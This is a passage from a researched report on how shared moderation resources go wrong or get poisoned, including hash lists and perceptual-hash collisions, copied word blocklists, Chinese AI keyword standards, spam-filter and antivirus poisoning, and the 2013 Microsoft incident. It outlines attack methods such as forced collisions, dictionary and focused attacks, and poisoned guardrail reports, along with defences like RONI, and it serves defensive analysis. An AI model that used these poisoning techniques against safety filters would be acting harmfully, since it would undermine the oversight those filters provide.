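Smaller companies may not review much. In October 2025, participants in a discussion on shared hash lists pointed out that such platforms have less capacity to check the material behind a match. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which summarises the discussion, adds that many of these systems are largely automated and that affected users may receive neither an explanation nor a way to object. The participants' suggestions included human review for high-risk entries, automatic warnings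 about unusual behaviour and a way for people to contest an entry. They didn't want to abandon the lists, and one thought that not using them probably posed larger human rights risks than using them.

A list operator could act on some of these suggestions without seeing any pictures. Each platform could report when its moderators reject a match, and the operator could suspend an entry after several independent rejections. GIFCT's feedback tool could serve this purpose if more members used it. For StopNCII, each suspension would need a quick review, because a victim's picture could spread again while the entry was suspended, and a careless platform might reject correct matches.

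Publishing the lists for outside auditors would create a privacy risk. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports generating approximations of images from their PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA hashes. GIFCT's statement that nobody can turn a hash back into the original is still strictly correct. But even a rough likeness of an intimate picture could hurt the person in it, so operators have good reason to restrict access to the hashes.

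### Unrelated pictures with the same hash

A false entry can arise without anyone making a false statement about a picture. A perceptual hash reduces millions of pixel values to a short code, so many different pictures must share each code. Two pictures with the same code are called a collision. Ordinary hashes also have collisions, but their codes change unpredictably when the picture changes, so it is very hard to produce a particular code on purpose. A perceptual hash's code changes gradually as a picture is edited, which allows the hash to recognise edited copies. It also allows someone who understands the hash well enough to alter a picture until its code matches that of an unrelated one.

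Most of the public evidence concerns NeuralHash, which Apple introduced in 2021 as part of a plan, later dropped, to detect known child abuse images in customers' photo libraries. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), researchers forced collisions for about 90% of their test images. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable. The researchers warned that such collisions could support attacks on a service provider or the persecution of political opponents.

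These researchers could examine NeuralHash's internal parameters because other people had already extracted them from Apple's software and published them. An attacker who can't examine the hash function has a harder task. However, *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) also reports that people had found collisions among ordinary, unaltered public images, so a wrong match can occur without an attacker. Deliberate collisions are more worrying because the attacker can choose the target.

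The 2024 paper on hash inversion describes the general attack as making small changes to a harmless image until it has a harmful image's hash, "or vice versa". The reverse, changing a harmful image until it has a harmless image's hash, is more troubling for a shared list. Suppose an extremist group publishes a propaganda picture with the same hash as a well-known news photograph. A moderator correctly decides to ban the propaganda and adds its hash to the list. That entry then also matches the news photograph at every company that uses the list. An innocent-looking picture could have the same effect if a contributor had some reason to add its hash.

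As with the poisoned reports in the Rapid Response study, checking the original isn't enough. Even the IWF's careful grading might miss such an entry, because the grader would see a picture that really is harmful. A moderator who saw the news photograph after a match would notice the mismatch immediately. A platform could also require a match under a second, unrelated hash function before acting automatically, because a picture altered to collide under one function would probably not collide under the other.

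The 90% figure doesn't show how often this would succeed against either list. StopNCII names PDQ, PhotoDNA and MD5 as its hashes, and GIFCT's examples of perceptual hashes are PDQ and TMK. An attack also has to survive resizing and compression by the platform where the picture first appears. Collisions matter less for StopNCII because nobody there inspects the original, so a dishonest submitter doesn't need one. A planted collision is a realistic possibility given this research, but none of these papers documents one in GIFCT's database or StopNCII's bank.

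### Deadlines and false notices

Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act of 2025 has required covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the deadline, and it sent warning letters to a dozen websites that same month. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC invites people to report any platform that misses the deadline.

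The duty also covers copies of the image and deepfakes, according to the agency's advice in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). Searching for copies by hand is rarely practical, so a platform will usually compute a hash of the image and look for matches. If it wrongly accepts one request, it can then block every copy on the site, including copies that other people had permission to post. SWGfL says StopNCII can help platforms comply and expects more of them to need it.

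For a request under the Act, Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a good-faith statement that the person shown didn't consent. A StopNCII hash comes with none of these, so by itself it probably doesn't trigger the 48-hour removal deadline. A signed request also gives the platform someone to question if the claim looks false, although a signature doesn't prevent false claims.

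A platform that keeps a picture up past the deadline risks action by the FTC, but the Act protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture later proves lawful. The Act sets no specific penalty for a false request. A cautious company with thousands of requests and two days to answer them will therefore tend to remove any picture it has doubts about. This helps real victims, which is the purpose of the law, but it also leaves the platform little reason to spend time considering the account of the performer whose photographs somebody else has reported.

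Automattic, which runs WordPress.com and Tumblr, reports that people continued to exploit the American copyright takedown system in the second half of 2025. The company says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that both that system and the EU's Digital Services Act are open to misuse, and that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit them. This evidence concerns notices, mostly copyright ones, rather than hash lists, but it shows that some people will make false claims to get lawful material removed when doing so is easy. A StopNCII submission is easier to make than a copyright notice.

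Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices and, if they continue, to stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. Small companies are generally exempt. The rule suits cases where someone sends hundreds of baseless complaints under one name, but it does little about a single false hash, which can block a picture indefinitely. A platform also can't suspend a StopNCII submitter whom it has no means of identifying. The rule doesn't fit GIFCT's database well either, because companies pass hashes to one another there and no member of the public sends a notice.

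Another part of the EU law may help more, because it requires a platform that removes a post to give the user its reasons and disclose any use of automated detection. Larger platforms must also handle complaints. These disclosures could tell the user that software had flagged the picture, but the law doesn't expressly require the platform to name the list behind the match. Without that name, the user can't ask the contributor to withdraw the entry.

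## Word blocklists copied from project to project

Anyone can read a word blocklist and copy it into a new product, unlike a shared hash, which doesn't reveal the picture behind it. The stock photo company Shutterstock created one such list to keep rude words out of search suggestions. Other developers later used it to discard about 30 million web pages from a dataset for training language models. The filter removed pages in African American English at nearly seven times the rate for White-aligned English.

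### From search suggestions to training data

Shutterstock wrote the list for its autocomplete server and recommendation engine. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the test for an entry is, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company concedes that the answer is subjective and varies with culture and language. It published the list on GitHub and invited people to add to it.

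A wrong entry does little harm in search suggestions. The list includes "sex", so autocomplete may never offer "sex education", but a customer can still type the phrase. The same entry did more damage in C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that C4's makers discarded every page that contained even one listed word.

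Blocklists are more likely to block harmless texts when those texts are long. Suppose one word in every 10,000 of harmless text is on the list. A five-word search suggestion would then contain a listed word about 0.05% of the time, and a 1,000-word article about 9.5% of the time. The rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that words occur independently, which real words don't. But a list that hardly ever blocks a harmless suggestion can still block many harmless articles. A guardrail that checks uploaded documents would have the same problem.

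### What the blocklist removed from C4

C4's blocklist used the same exact matching as a guardrail's word filter, though it was applied to training data. Dodge and colleagues measured its effect by building a second version of C4 with every filter except the blocklist. That version had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), compared with 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens in C4. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages that stayed.

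The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 of these pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics.

The researchers also searched for 22 word patterns referring to gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. The filter was most likely to remove pages mentioning a sexual orientation. In a random sample of 50 pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sample was therefore material the filter was meant to remove, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

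Dodge and colleagues estimated each text's dialect of English using a model built from 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data. The model does not identify who wrote a text.

| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

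Nobody counted how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmless, so these aren't false positive rates. A model trained on tweets may also misjudge long web pages. But the gap is very large, probably in part because the list includes a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence.

The web snapshot, C4's other filters or the dialect model must account for most of the shortage of African American English in C4, rather than the blocklist. If the blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and the rest make up 0.07% of the dataset, those pages would have made up only about 0.11% without it.

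Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to work less well on text by and about the people it leaves out, though they didn't train any models to test this. They advise against using blocklists to build web datasets, partly because a blocklist misses hateful or lewd text that contains none of the listed words.

### Where the list is now

The list that C4 used seems to have been abandoned. The successor project *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2* describes Shutterstock's version as no longer maintained. The new list merges many older ones and has over 50,000 words in 75 languages, but native speakers still need to review it.

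The original list is still available. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports online moderators, includes it among word lists that apps could use to restrict posts and usernames or flag them for human review. IFTAS also urges caution with word filters in any language. JavaScript programmers can install the list through Shutterstock's *naughty-words* package. A package directory lists 44,925 downloads without giving a time period, so the figure doesn't show how many products use the package today. It is also unclear how many AI developers still use the list to filter training data.

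Other packages contain altered copies. The word list in *sensitive_words*, a package for the programming language Rust, started as Shutterstock's, but its maintainers changed it heavily. A separate set of copies began with a Google project called "what do you love". A programmer made that project's list available, and it later became the basis for web-mech's *badwords-list*. An entry may have been copied several times since someone first chose it, and a correction to the original won't reach the copies unless their maintainers notice it.

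### How a word gets in or out

On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public list, but only people with write access can accept it. The account that hosts Shutterstock's list, LDNOOBW, keeps the list and the JavaScript package in separate repositories, so a change to the list reaches the package's users only after somebody publishes a new version. Products that download the list directly from GitHub can get the change without a new version of the package.

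A reviewer sees the proposed word but not the harmless messages it would block. Shutterstock especially invites additions in languages other than English, which its reviewers may not be able to read. Removals go through the same process, so a bad one could stop every product that follows the list from blocking that word.

No malicious edit to this list appears to be on public record. That is only mildly reassuring, because the list's criteria are subjective and a malicious addition could look like an over-cautious one. An abandoned list keeps its old mistakes but gains few new ones unless someone takes over the account.

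Developers can protect themselves by pinning, or setting their software to use one exact version of a list. Many instead accept any new release with the same first number, such as every version that begins with 1, because by convention these releases shouldn't break existing programs. Adding a word to a list won't crash anything, so it seems to qualify as a minor change, even though it may alter thousands of a guardrail's decisions.

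#### One added word

Suppose a volunteer adds "strip" to a public blocklist because it can mean undressing. The word also appears in "comic strip", "Gaza Strip" and "diabetes test strips". Four hypothetical products use the list in different ways.

| Product | How it gets the list | After the addition | After maintainers remove the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chatbot | Downloads the newest file every night | Blocks "strip" from the next day | Recovers the next day |
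| News site's comment filter | Takes the newest 1.x release at each rebuild | Blocks "strip" after the next release and rebuild | Recovers after another release and rebuild |
| School search tool | Uses an exact version from before the addition | Doesn't change | Doesn't change |
| Game's chat filter | Holds a copy that a programmer made while "strip" was listed | Blocks "strip" from the day of the copy | Keeps blocking until someone edits the copy |

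If the pharmacy's chatbot receives 50,000 harmless messages a day and wrongly blocks 100 of them, its false positive rate is 0.2%. If it also blocks 400 more of them because they mention test strips, the rate rises to 1% overnight, even though nobody at the pharmacy has changed anything.

The school avoided the mistake by pinning its version, but it will miss new slurs until someone updates the tool. If it had pinned the version with the bad entry, it would, like the game, still have an entry that the original list no longer contains.

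It is safer to pin the blocklist to one version and test each new version before adopting it. Exact matching takes little compute, so the pharmacy could run the new list over a day's harmless messages and count how many each added word would block. "Strip" would stand out because it would block 400 messages. A rare surname or village name would block too few to notice, so somebody should also read the added words.

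### Keyword libraries in China's standards

In China, official standards for generative AI set minimum sizes for keyword lists and call for weekly updates. The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, which took effect in November 2025. It mainly concerns services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. One appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism and pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Another appendix sets out the banks a provider should build.

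| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum for each category | Minimum update frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 200 for each of the eight "core values" risks, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Questions for testing the safety of answers | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly |
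| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects, such as China's political system, history, gender and health | Monthly |

The predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, gives the same sizes and frequencies. Neither text makes them strictly compulsory. The 2024 document mostly uses "should" where it gives a number, and failing such a provision doesn't affect the overall result of an assessment. The 2025 numbers are in an appendix provided for reference, and a guide to the rules by Tech Jacks Solutions lists the whole standard as recommended rather than mandatory.

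Providers have a strong reason to comply because officials see their lists. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide to registering algorithms and AI models, lists blocked keywords and test questions among the documents a company submits. The provincial internet regulator reviews them and runs its own tests before passing the application to the national regulator.

The category minimums for keywords add up to only 2,500. A company can choose the other 7,500 from any category, so a library could concentrate heavily on one subject or group of people and still have the recommended size and coverage.

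The standard is also stricter about training data than about keywords. For data that teaches a model to give safe answers, one person must label each item and a different person must approve it. The keyword section requires neither this review nor a test of how many harmless messages a word would block. A weekly update could remove poorly chosen keywords as well as add new ones, but the standard sets a minimum size for the list and no maximum.

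Over-blocking has one limit. Testers draw at least 300 questions from the bank of questions the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them, or 15 out of 300. It must also refuse at least 95% of a similar sample from the bank of questions it should refuse. Because the provider writes both banks, the provider could make the first test easy by including only uncontroversial questions about history or religion. The provider of a specialised model can also leave subjects outside the model's field out of the first bank and put them in the second.

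The 5% limit applies to the model's refusals, so a test of the model alone would miss a bad entry in a separate keyword filter. Guangzhou's guide partly addresses this by requiring two test accounts, one with the provider's additional moderation and one without. Officials who ask both accounts the same harmless questions can see which ones the extra filters block.

Under the 2024 document, a provider should suspend service or take similar action when someone enters prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. If the provider counts these by keyword matches, a person who keeps asking about a wrongly listed subject could be refused answers and then lose access to the service. The 2025 standard keeps the penalty but lets the provider set the threshold, which it must publish.

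A political keyword that the state wants blocked isn't poisoning in this report's sense, because the guardrail is doing what its operator intends. But the keyword affects someone trying to discuss the subject the same way a planted entry would.

### Who compiles Chinese keyword lists

Research by Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, suggests that companies in China mostly compile their own keyword lists. If a central authority issued the keywords, one bad entry could spread across the whole country. The group's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) covers over 200 games and more than 180,000 keywords. The games stored their lists inside the app, so the researchers could extract and compare them. They tested whether lists were more alike when games came from the same place, belonged to the same genre, were approved around the same time, or shared a developer or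 publisher. Only a shared developer or publisher consistently predicted similar lists.

Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, gives the study's correlations as 0.17 for a shared developer and 0.15 for a shared publisher. Both are weak, perhaps partly because few pairs of games have the same developer. City, province and genre showed no significant correlation.

The companies must still submit their lists to regulators, and can be fined or lose their licences if they break content rules. Omitting a word can therefore cost a company much more than including an unnecessary one, so it has little reason to remove a doubtful entry. Some entries are hard to explain. Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata's slides for the games study, *Measuring Decentralization of Chinese Keyword Censorship via Mobile Games*, show that a chat program's list included the English phrase "Baby Mama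 Drama".

Lists from other kinds of apps also differ widely. Earlier work found that only 3% of the unique keywords in the chat programs TOM-Skype and Sina UC appeared in both, according to Lantern. A 2015 study of four video platforms found little overlap between companies.

The largest collection comes from individual programmers. For *The effect of information controls on developers in China*, Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and Ruan (2018) searched GitHub in 2016 and found 1,054 Chinese blocklists with 215,007 different keywords. The median list had 1,026 keywords, about a tenth of the minimum set by the later AI standards, and the longest had 38,237.

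To compare the lists, the researchers divided the number of keywords two lists share by the number that appear in either, so two lists of ten words with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. They also checked whether one list contained most of another, which would suggest that somebody had extended a copy. Both methods showed very little overlap, apart from a small core of common entries. "Falun", from the banned religious movement Falun Gong, was on 689 lists. The search favoured lists that resembled ones already known, so it is unlikely to explain the low overlap by itself. But the comparison counted only exact keywords, and two lists with different words could still cover the same subjects.

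Knockel and colleagues couldn't explain where the lists came from. Most seemed too long for one programmer to have written, but too different from each other to have a common source. Still, direct copying was widespread, since only 524 of the 1,054 lists were distinct. A bad entry in a popular list could therefore spread to many projects, though no central list would carry it to all of them.

Companies can also change their lists quickly for political reasons. In the days before the 30th anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the streaming platform YY added keywords about memorials and activism in Hong Kong, according to Citizen Lab's *被灭声的周年纪念* ("The silenced anniversary").

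All of these studies predate China's rules for generative AI. AI companies' keyword libraries may overlap more than the older lists, because they now have to cover the same 17 categories. Outsiders usually can't check, since most AI services keep their filters on their own servers. Models that run on a user's phone or computer may be an exception. The 2025 standard requires their output to be checked on the device with keyword libraries or similar technology, and requires those libraries to be updated regularly when the device is online. Researchers might be able to extract and compare these libraries as they did with the games' lists.

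## Attackers who corrupted spam filters and antivirus signatures

Spam filters and antivirus products have faced real attackers, whereas the attacks on Membrane and Rapid Response were experiments and Shutterstock's word list has no known malicious edit. Spammers have tried to retrain Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate, and in March 2013 someone tricked Microsoft's antivirus software into treating a printer installer as malware.

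### How an ordinary word becomes a sign of spam

A Bayesian spam filter learns from mail that people have already labelled. SpamBayes, an open-source filter of this kind, gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score = *s* / (*s* + *h*),

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages that do. A word that appears only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that appears only in spam scores 1. (The filter also pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value, which the example below ignores.)

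Suppose the filter has learned from 1,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages. An attacker then sends 20 messages that contain all three words in the table, and the recipients correctly mark them as spam. The poisoning rate is about 1%. All the counts are invented.

| Word | Legitimate messages containing it | Spam containing it, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
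| meeting | 200 | 20 → 40 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| budget | 10 | 1 → 21 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| surveyor | 2 | 0 → 20 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

Each word gains the same 20 appearances in spam. That hardly matters for "meeting", which already appears in hundreds of the filter's training messages, but it turns the rarer "budget" into a sign of spam. A long business email contains dozens of words about as common as "budget".

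SpamBayes scores a message by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5. By default, it labels a message scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate and one scoring above 0.9 as spam. It labels anything in between as "unsure", and some email programs move those messages to a separate folder.

Every message in this example has the correct label, but learning from the attacker's messages leads the filter to misclassify other people's messages. The poisoned attack reports in Rapid Response work the same way.

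### The SpamBayes experiments

In a 2008 paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested such attacks on a public collection of emails, many of them from the energy company Enron. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the SpamBayes filter on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker could write the text of some messages but had little control over the headers, and every attack message entered the training set labelled as spam.

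Researchers tested a "dictionary attack" on a spam filter trained on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. They filled each attack email with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in emails.

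A spammer can benefit from this attack even though it causes over-blocking, because people who keep losing legitimate mail may switch the filter off and then see all the spam.

The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because the attack messages were very long. At a poisoning rate of 2%, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail. A length limit would have stopped this version, and Amazon Bedrock's limit of 100 characters per sample phrase would rule out anything similar.

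A second attack, the "focused attack", does not need such bulk. The attacker guesses what a particular future email will say and sends spam containing the same words. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants the filter to block a rival's bid, and so sends spam that mentions the rival's name, products and staff. In one test, they added 300 attack messages to 5,000 ordinary ones. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The test used only 20 target emails, so the 60% figure is rough.

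### Testing an entry's effect before admission

The researchers' main defence, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how each new message would affect the filter. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing mail, trains one filter with the new message and one without it, and compares their mistakes on the test messages. It repeats this five times with fresh samples and rejects the new message if the average damage is large.

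In a small trial, RONI completely separated dictionary attack messages from ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. In larger tests, RONI still caught every dictionary message, but it also threw out about 3% of ordinary mail. The share of legitimate messages that the filter recognised fell from 97% to 95%, though the filter also caught more spam. Training took roughly 100 times as long.

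RONI mostly failed against the focused attack. Its test messages came from past mail, which may not resemble a rival's future bid, so the poisoned message appeared harmless.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's two thresholds after each training run. Legitimate mail then never landed in the spam folder, but the filter labeled almost all spam "unsure" even at a poisoning rate of 1%, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

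A test like RONI needs no retraining when a guardrail compares messages with stored examples, and it would be about as simple as trying a new blocklist on a day's harmless messages. The credit union's bad savings entry would have failed it at once.

If a guardrail is trained on its example bank, each test requires training it again. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to build a classifier in its test of rapid response, so at that rate testing 900 reports one at a time would take about three weeks of continuous training. Operators would have to test reports in groups, such as all those from one contributor.

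Groups of planted entries have a further advantage, because some entries do damage only together. In CaseLaw, it takes nine planted cases to overturn a unanimous vote, so a test that judged each case separately against the existing library would admit all nine.

Antivirus companies have long tested their own updates in a similar way. *Fighting false positives* (Kaspersky, 2012) describes an automatic system that has collected new detections every hour since 2004 and tested them in several stages. Eugene Kaspersky, co-founder of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, says that checking against a stored collection of files is necessary but nowhere near enough.

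### Allergy attacks

Network security research had already raised doubts about stored test collections. In the early 2000s, researchers built systems to stop worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. A new worm could spread faster than people could analyse it, so these systems watched network traffic and wrote their own signatures, or patterns to block.

Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could make an automatic signature generator block legitimate traffic to the network it protected. One such system, Autograph, picked out machines that behaved suspiciously and derived blocking rules from their traffic. An attacker's machine could attract suspicion on purpose and then send traffic that looked like ordinary requests. Autograph would then generate rules that also blocked those requests when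 they came from legitimate users.

In a follow-up study, Chung and Mok argued that the obvious defense, discarding any new signature that matches a collection of normal traffic, doesn't work when normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They devised two attacks that this check can't stop. Guardrail operators who test new entries on stored harmless messages can expect similar gaps. For example, messages collected last month won't mention a company founded this week, so an attacker can target that company's name.

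### Spam reported as legitimate in Gmail

Spammers tried to corrupt Gmail's filter by marking messages in the spam folder as not spam, hoping that the filter would learn to let similar messages through. Advanced spam groups do this regularly, according to Bursztein (2018) in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's work against abuse. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

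This is good evidence that attackers will put sustained effort into corrupting a deployed filter's training data. It is weaker evidence about whether they succeed, because Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports each campaign contained or whether more spam reached inboxes.

He recommends three countermeasures:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses, either with a cap or by giving less weight to each further report from the same user.
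- Compare the new classifier with the old one before release, for instance in a shadow run.
- Keep a "golden" set of known attacks and normal content, and don't release a classifier that fails on it.

How well a limit on each account's influence works depends on how hard it is to get more accounts. Suppose an account's first report counts in full, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. A thousand reports from one account then count as about 7.5, but a thousand reports from separate accounts still count as a thousand. Bursztein notes that such limits have helped create a black market in accounts and internet addresses.

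The other two countermeasures would probably reveal a mass campaign, but they share RONI's weakness against narrow targets.

Gmail also combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so skewing one component may not be enough to get a spam campaign through.

User reports can cause over-blocking too. Bursztein saw a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and he warns that people will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users. He advises checking that each report is authentic and weighing it with other evidence before applying any penalty.

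### How antivirus vendors copied one another

Antivirus products face this danger from competitors' mistakes as well as from outsiders. By 2010 some companies received tens of thousands of suspicious files a day, too many for people to examine. They swapped samples and used VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through many companies' scanners and shares the results with those companies. If several rivals called a file malicious, a company could save time by doing the same.

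Product tests encouraged antivirus vendors to match other scanners' results. Magazines often ordered cheap tests on hundreds of thousands of files that nobody had checked properly, and testers judged the files partly by what most scanners reported. A product that correctly ignored a harmless file could therefore lose points for not flagging it.

Kaspersky Lab demonstrated the effect publicly. *On the way to better testing*, a post on the company's research site, Securelist, describes how staff created 20 harmless files, added fake detections for ten of them, and repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, other companies also flagged all ten files with fake detections, and as many as 14 companies flagged some of them. The post gives no results for the other ten files, which would have shown how many scanners were simply over-cautious. The year before, a German computer magazine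 had run a similar experiment with one file, which more than 20 scanners eventually flagged.

ESET, a Slovak rival, thought Kaspersky Lab had made too much of this. According to ESET's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and at least one had merely called them "suspicious". ESET blamed the failure to check samples, whatever their source. It also suspected that the fake detections had spread further than Kaspersky Lab realised, since at least two products had reportedly begun to flag a trivial new program built with the same tools. An analyst from each company then co-wrote Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, and the two agreed that false detections do pass from vendor to vendor.

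Copying could also start by accident. Panda Security had released a harmless file for testing its own product. The company's *Automated false positives* reports that in March 2010 Kaspersky's scanner wrongly identified the file as Bredolab, a program that gives outsiders access to a computer. Within days other scanners flagged it too, often under the same name. Independent analysts were unlikely to make the same mistake, so the matching name is strong evidence of copying. Shared moderation lists could preserve similar clues if each entry kept its contributor's original label.

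### The attack on Microsoft in March 2013

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged three legitimate programs as malware: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours and then traced them to hundreds of clean files, altered to look malicious, that somebody had fed its automated systems a day earlier. The systems had written signatures that also matched the original files.

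This is deliberate poisoning of a deployed security product, reported by the company that made it. In *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, Microsoft's Batchelder and Jia (2013) treat the March files as an attempt to find weaknesses in the automation rather than an attack on the printers. If so, hundreds of thousands of people were harmed by a test. From late April, the sender anonymously submitted about 2,000 more files, which many vendors passed on to one another. Two reached the collection that a testing organisation used in August to rate antivirus products.

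Microsoft then changed its systems to recognise altered clean files and block them only by exact match, so a wrong signature could no longer block the original files. The company also wanted vendors to state the provenance of the samples they shared.

Other companies described similar trouble. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by iTnews, reports that Avast found many doctored network drivers and that AVG received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years. AVG said the waves stopped after it introduced special filters. Nobody publicly identified the attacker. Dennis Batchelder of Microsoft told his staff not to try to identify the attacker because the whole industry had the same weakness, in that "our systems were based on trust."

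### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of secretly causing such errors. They said the company had tricked rivals' products into flagging clean files, on and off for more than ten years, with a peak between 2009 and 2013. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees also said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish companies he felt were copying his software.

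Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had run only the 2010 experiment, using harmless files that it later gave to journalists. It also said it had been the victim of a similar attack in 2012, when its products wrongly flagged files from the gaming platform Steam and the internet companies Tencent and Mail.ru. Two weeks after the first story, Reuters asked about emails said to come from inside the company. Kaspersky Lab (2015) questioned whether the emails were genuine and denied the allegation again.

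The public evidence doesn't settle who was behind the attacks. Both accusers were anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail. iTnews reported that Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident. Microsoft, AVG and Avast had described the attacks on their products months earlier, but didn't comment on who was responsible when Reuters asked them about the accusation. Avast's chief operating officer had previously suspected well-equipped malware writers who wanted some fun.

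The 2010 experiment shows that Kaspersky Lab understood how false detections spread and objected to being copied. That makes a motive conceivable, but because the company had published its method, many other people also understood how false detections spread.

Boris Sharov, the head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky Lab's main Russian competitor, also doubted the story. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had done a comparable test, sending two slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and telling them the files were clean. Seven products flagged the files at first, and about half of all products did so a week later, although Dr.Web never had. His account suggests that a false detection can spread without anyone planting one. But Sharov had no inside knowledge of what Kaspersky Lab did, and he gave the interview partly to criticise rivals that follow others' verdicts.

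### How guardrail banks compare

Guardrail banks usually take in far less material than Gmail or an antivirus company. This helps attackers, who needed mass campaigns against Gmail but would need only nine cases in CaseLaw or 18 reports in the Rapid Response study. It also helps defenders, because a few people could read 900 attack reports within days, while no antivirus company could have had analysts read every file it received.

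Operators of guardrails often know more about their contributors, too. The files that fooled Microsoft came from an anonymous sender, whereas an edit to an Azure bank requires a key and HackerOne reports come from registered accounts. StopNCII is an exception, for good reasons. But known contributors can still be unreliable. Antivirus companies knew which rivals they were copying, and the false detections spread because they trusted those rivals. GIFCT's members rely on one another in much the same way, though they usually use human review, a safeguard the antivirus companies lacked.

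Correction should be faster for most guardrails, whether the operator deletes an entry or retrains a classifier. Microsoft's eight hours were enough to affect hundreds of thousands of customers because its signatures reached so many computers so quickly. Noticing the error usually takes longest. When antivirus software disables a printer, its owner calls for help, as many did in March 2013. Someone whose chatbot declines a question about contract law may just rephrase it or give up. Meta kept the Colombian cartoon in its bank even after 210 successful appeals.

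The guardrail studies can't show how often such attacks happen, because the researchers attacked their own copies. The wrong entries in Meta's and GIFCT's live banks look like mistakes. But Microsoft's errors also looked like an ordinary fault until engineers examined the files behind them. An operator who deletes a bad entry without investigating it would never learn whether someone had planted it.
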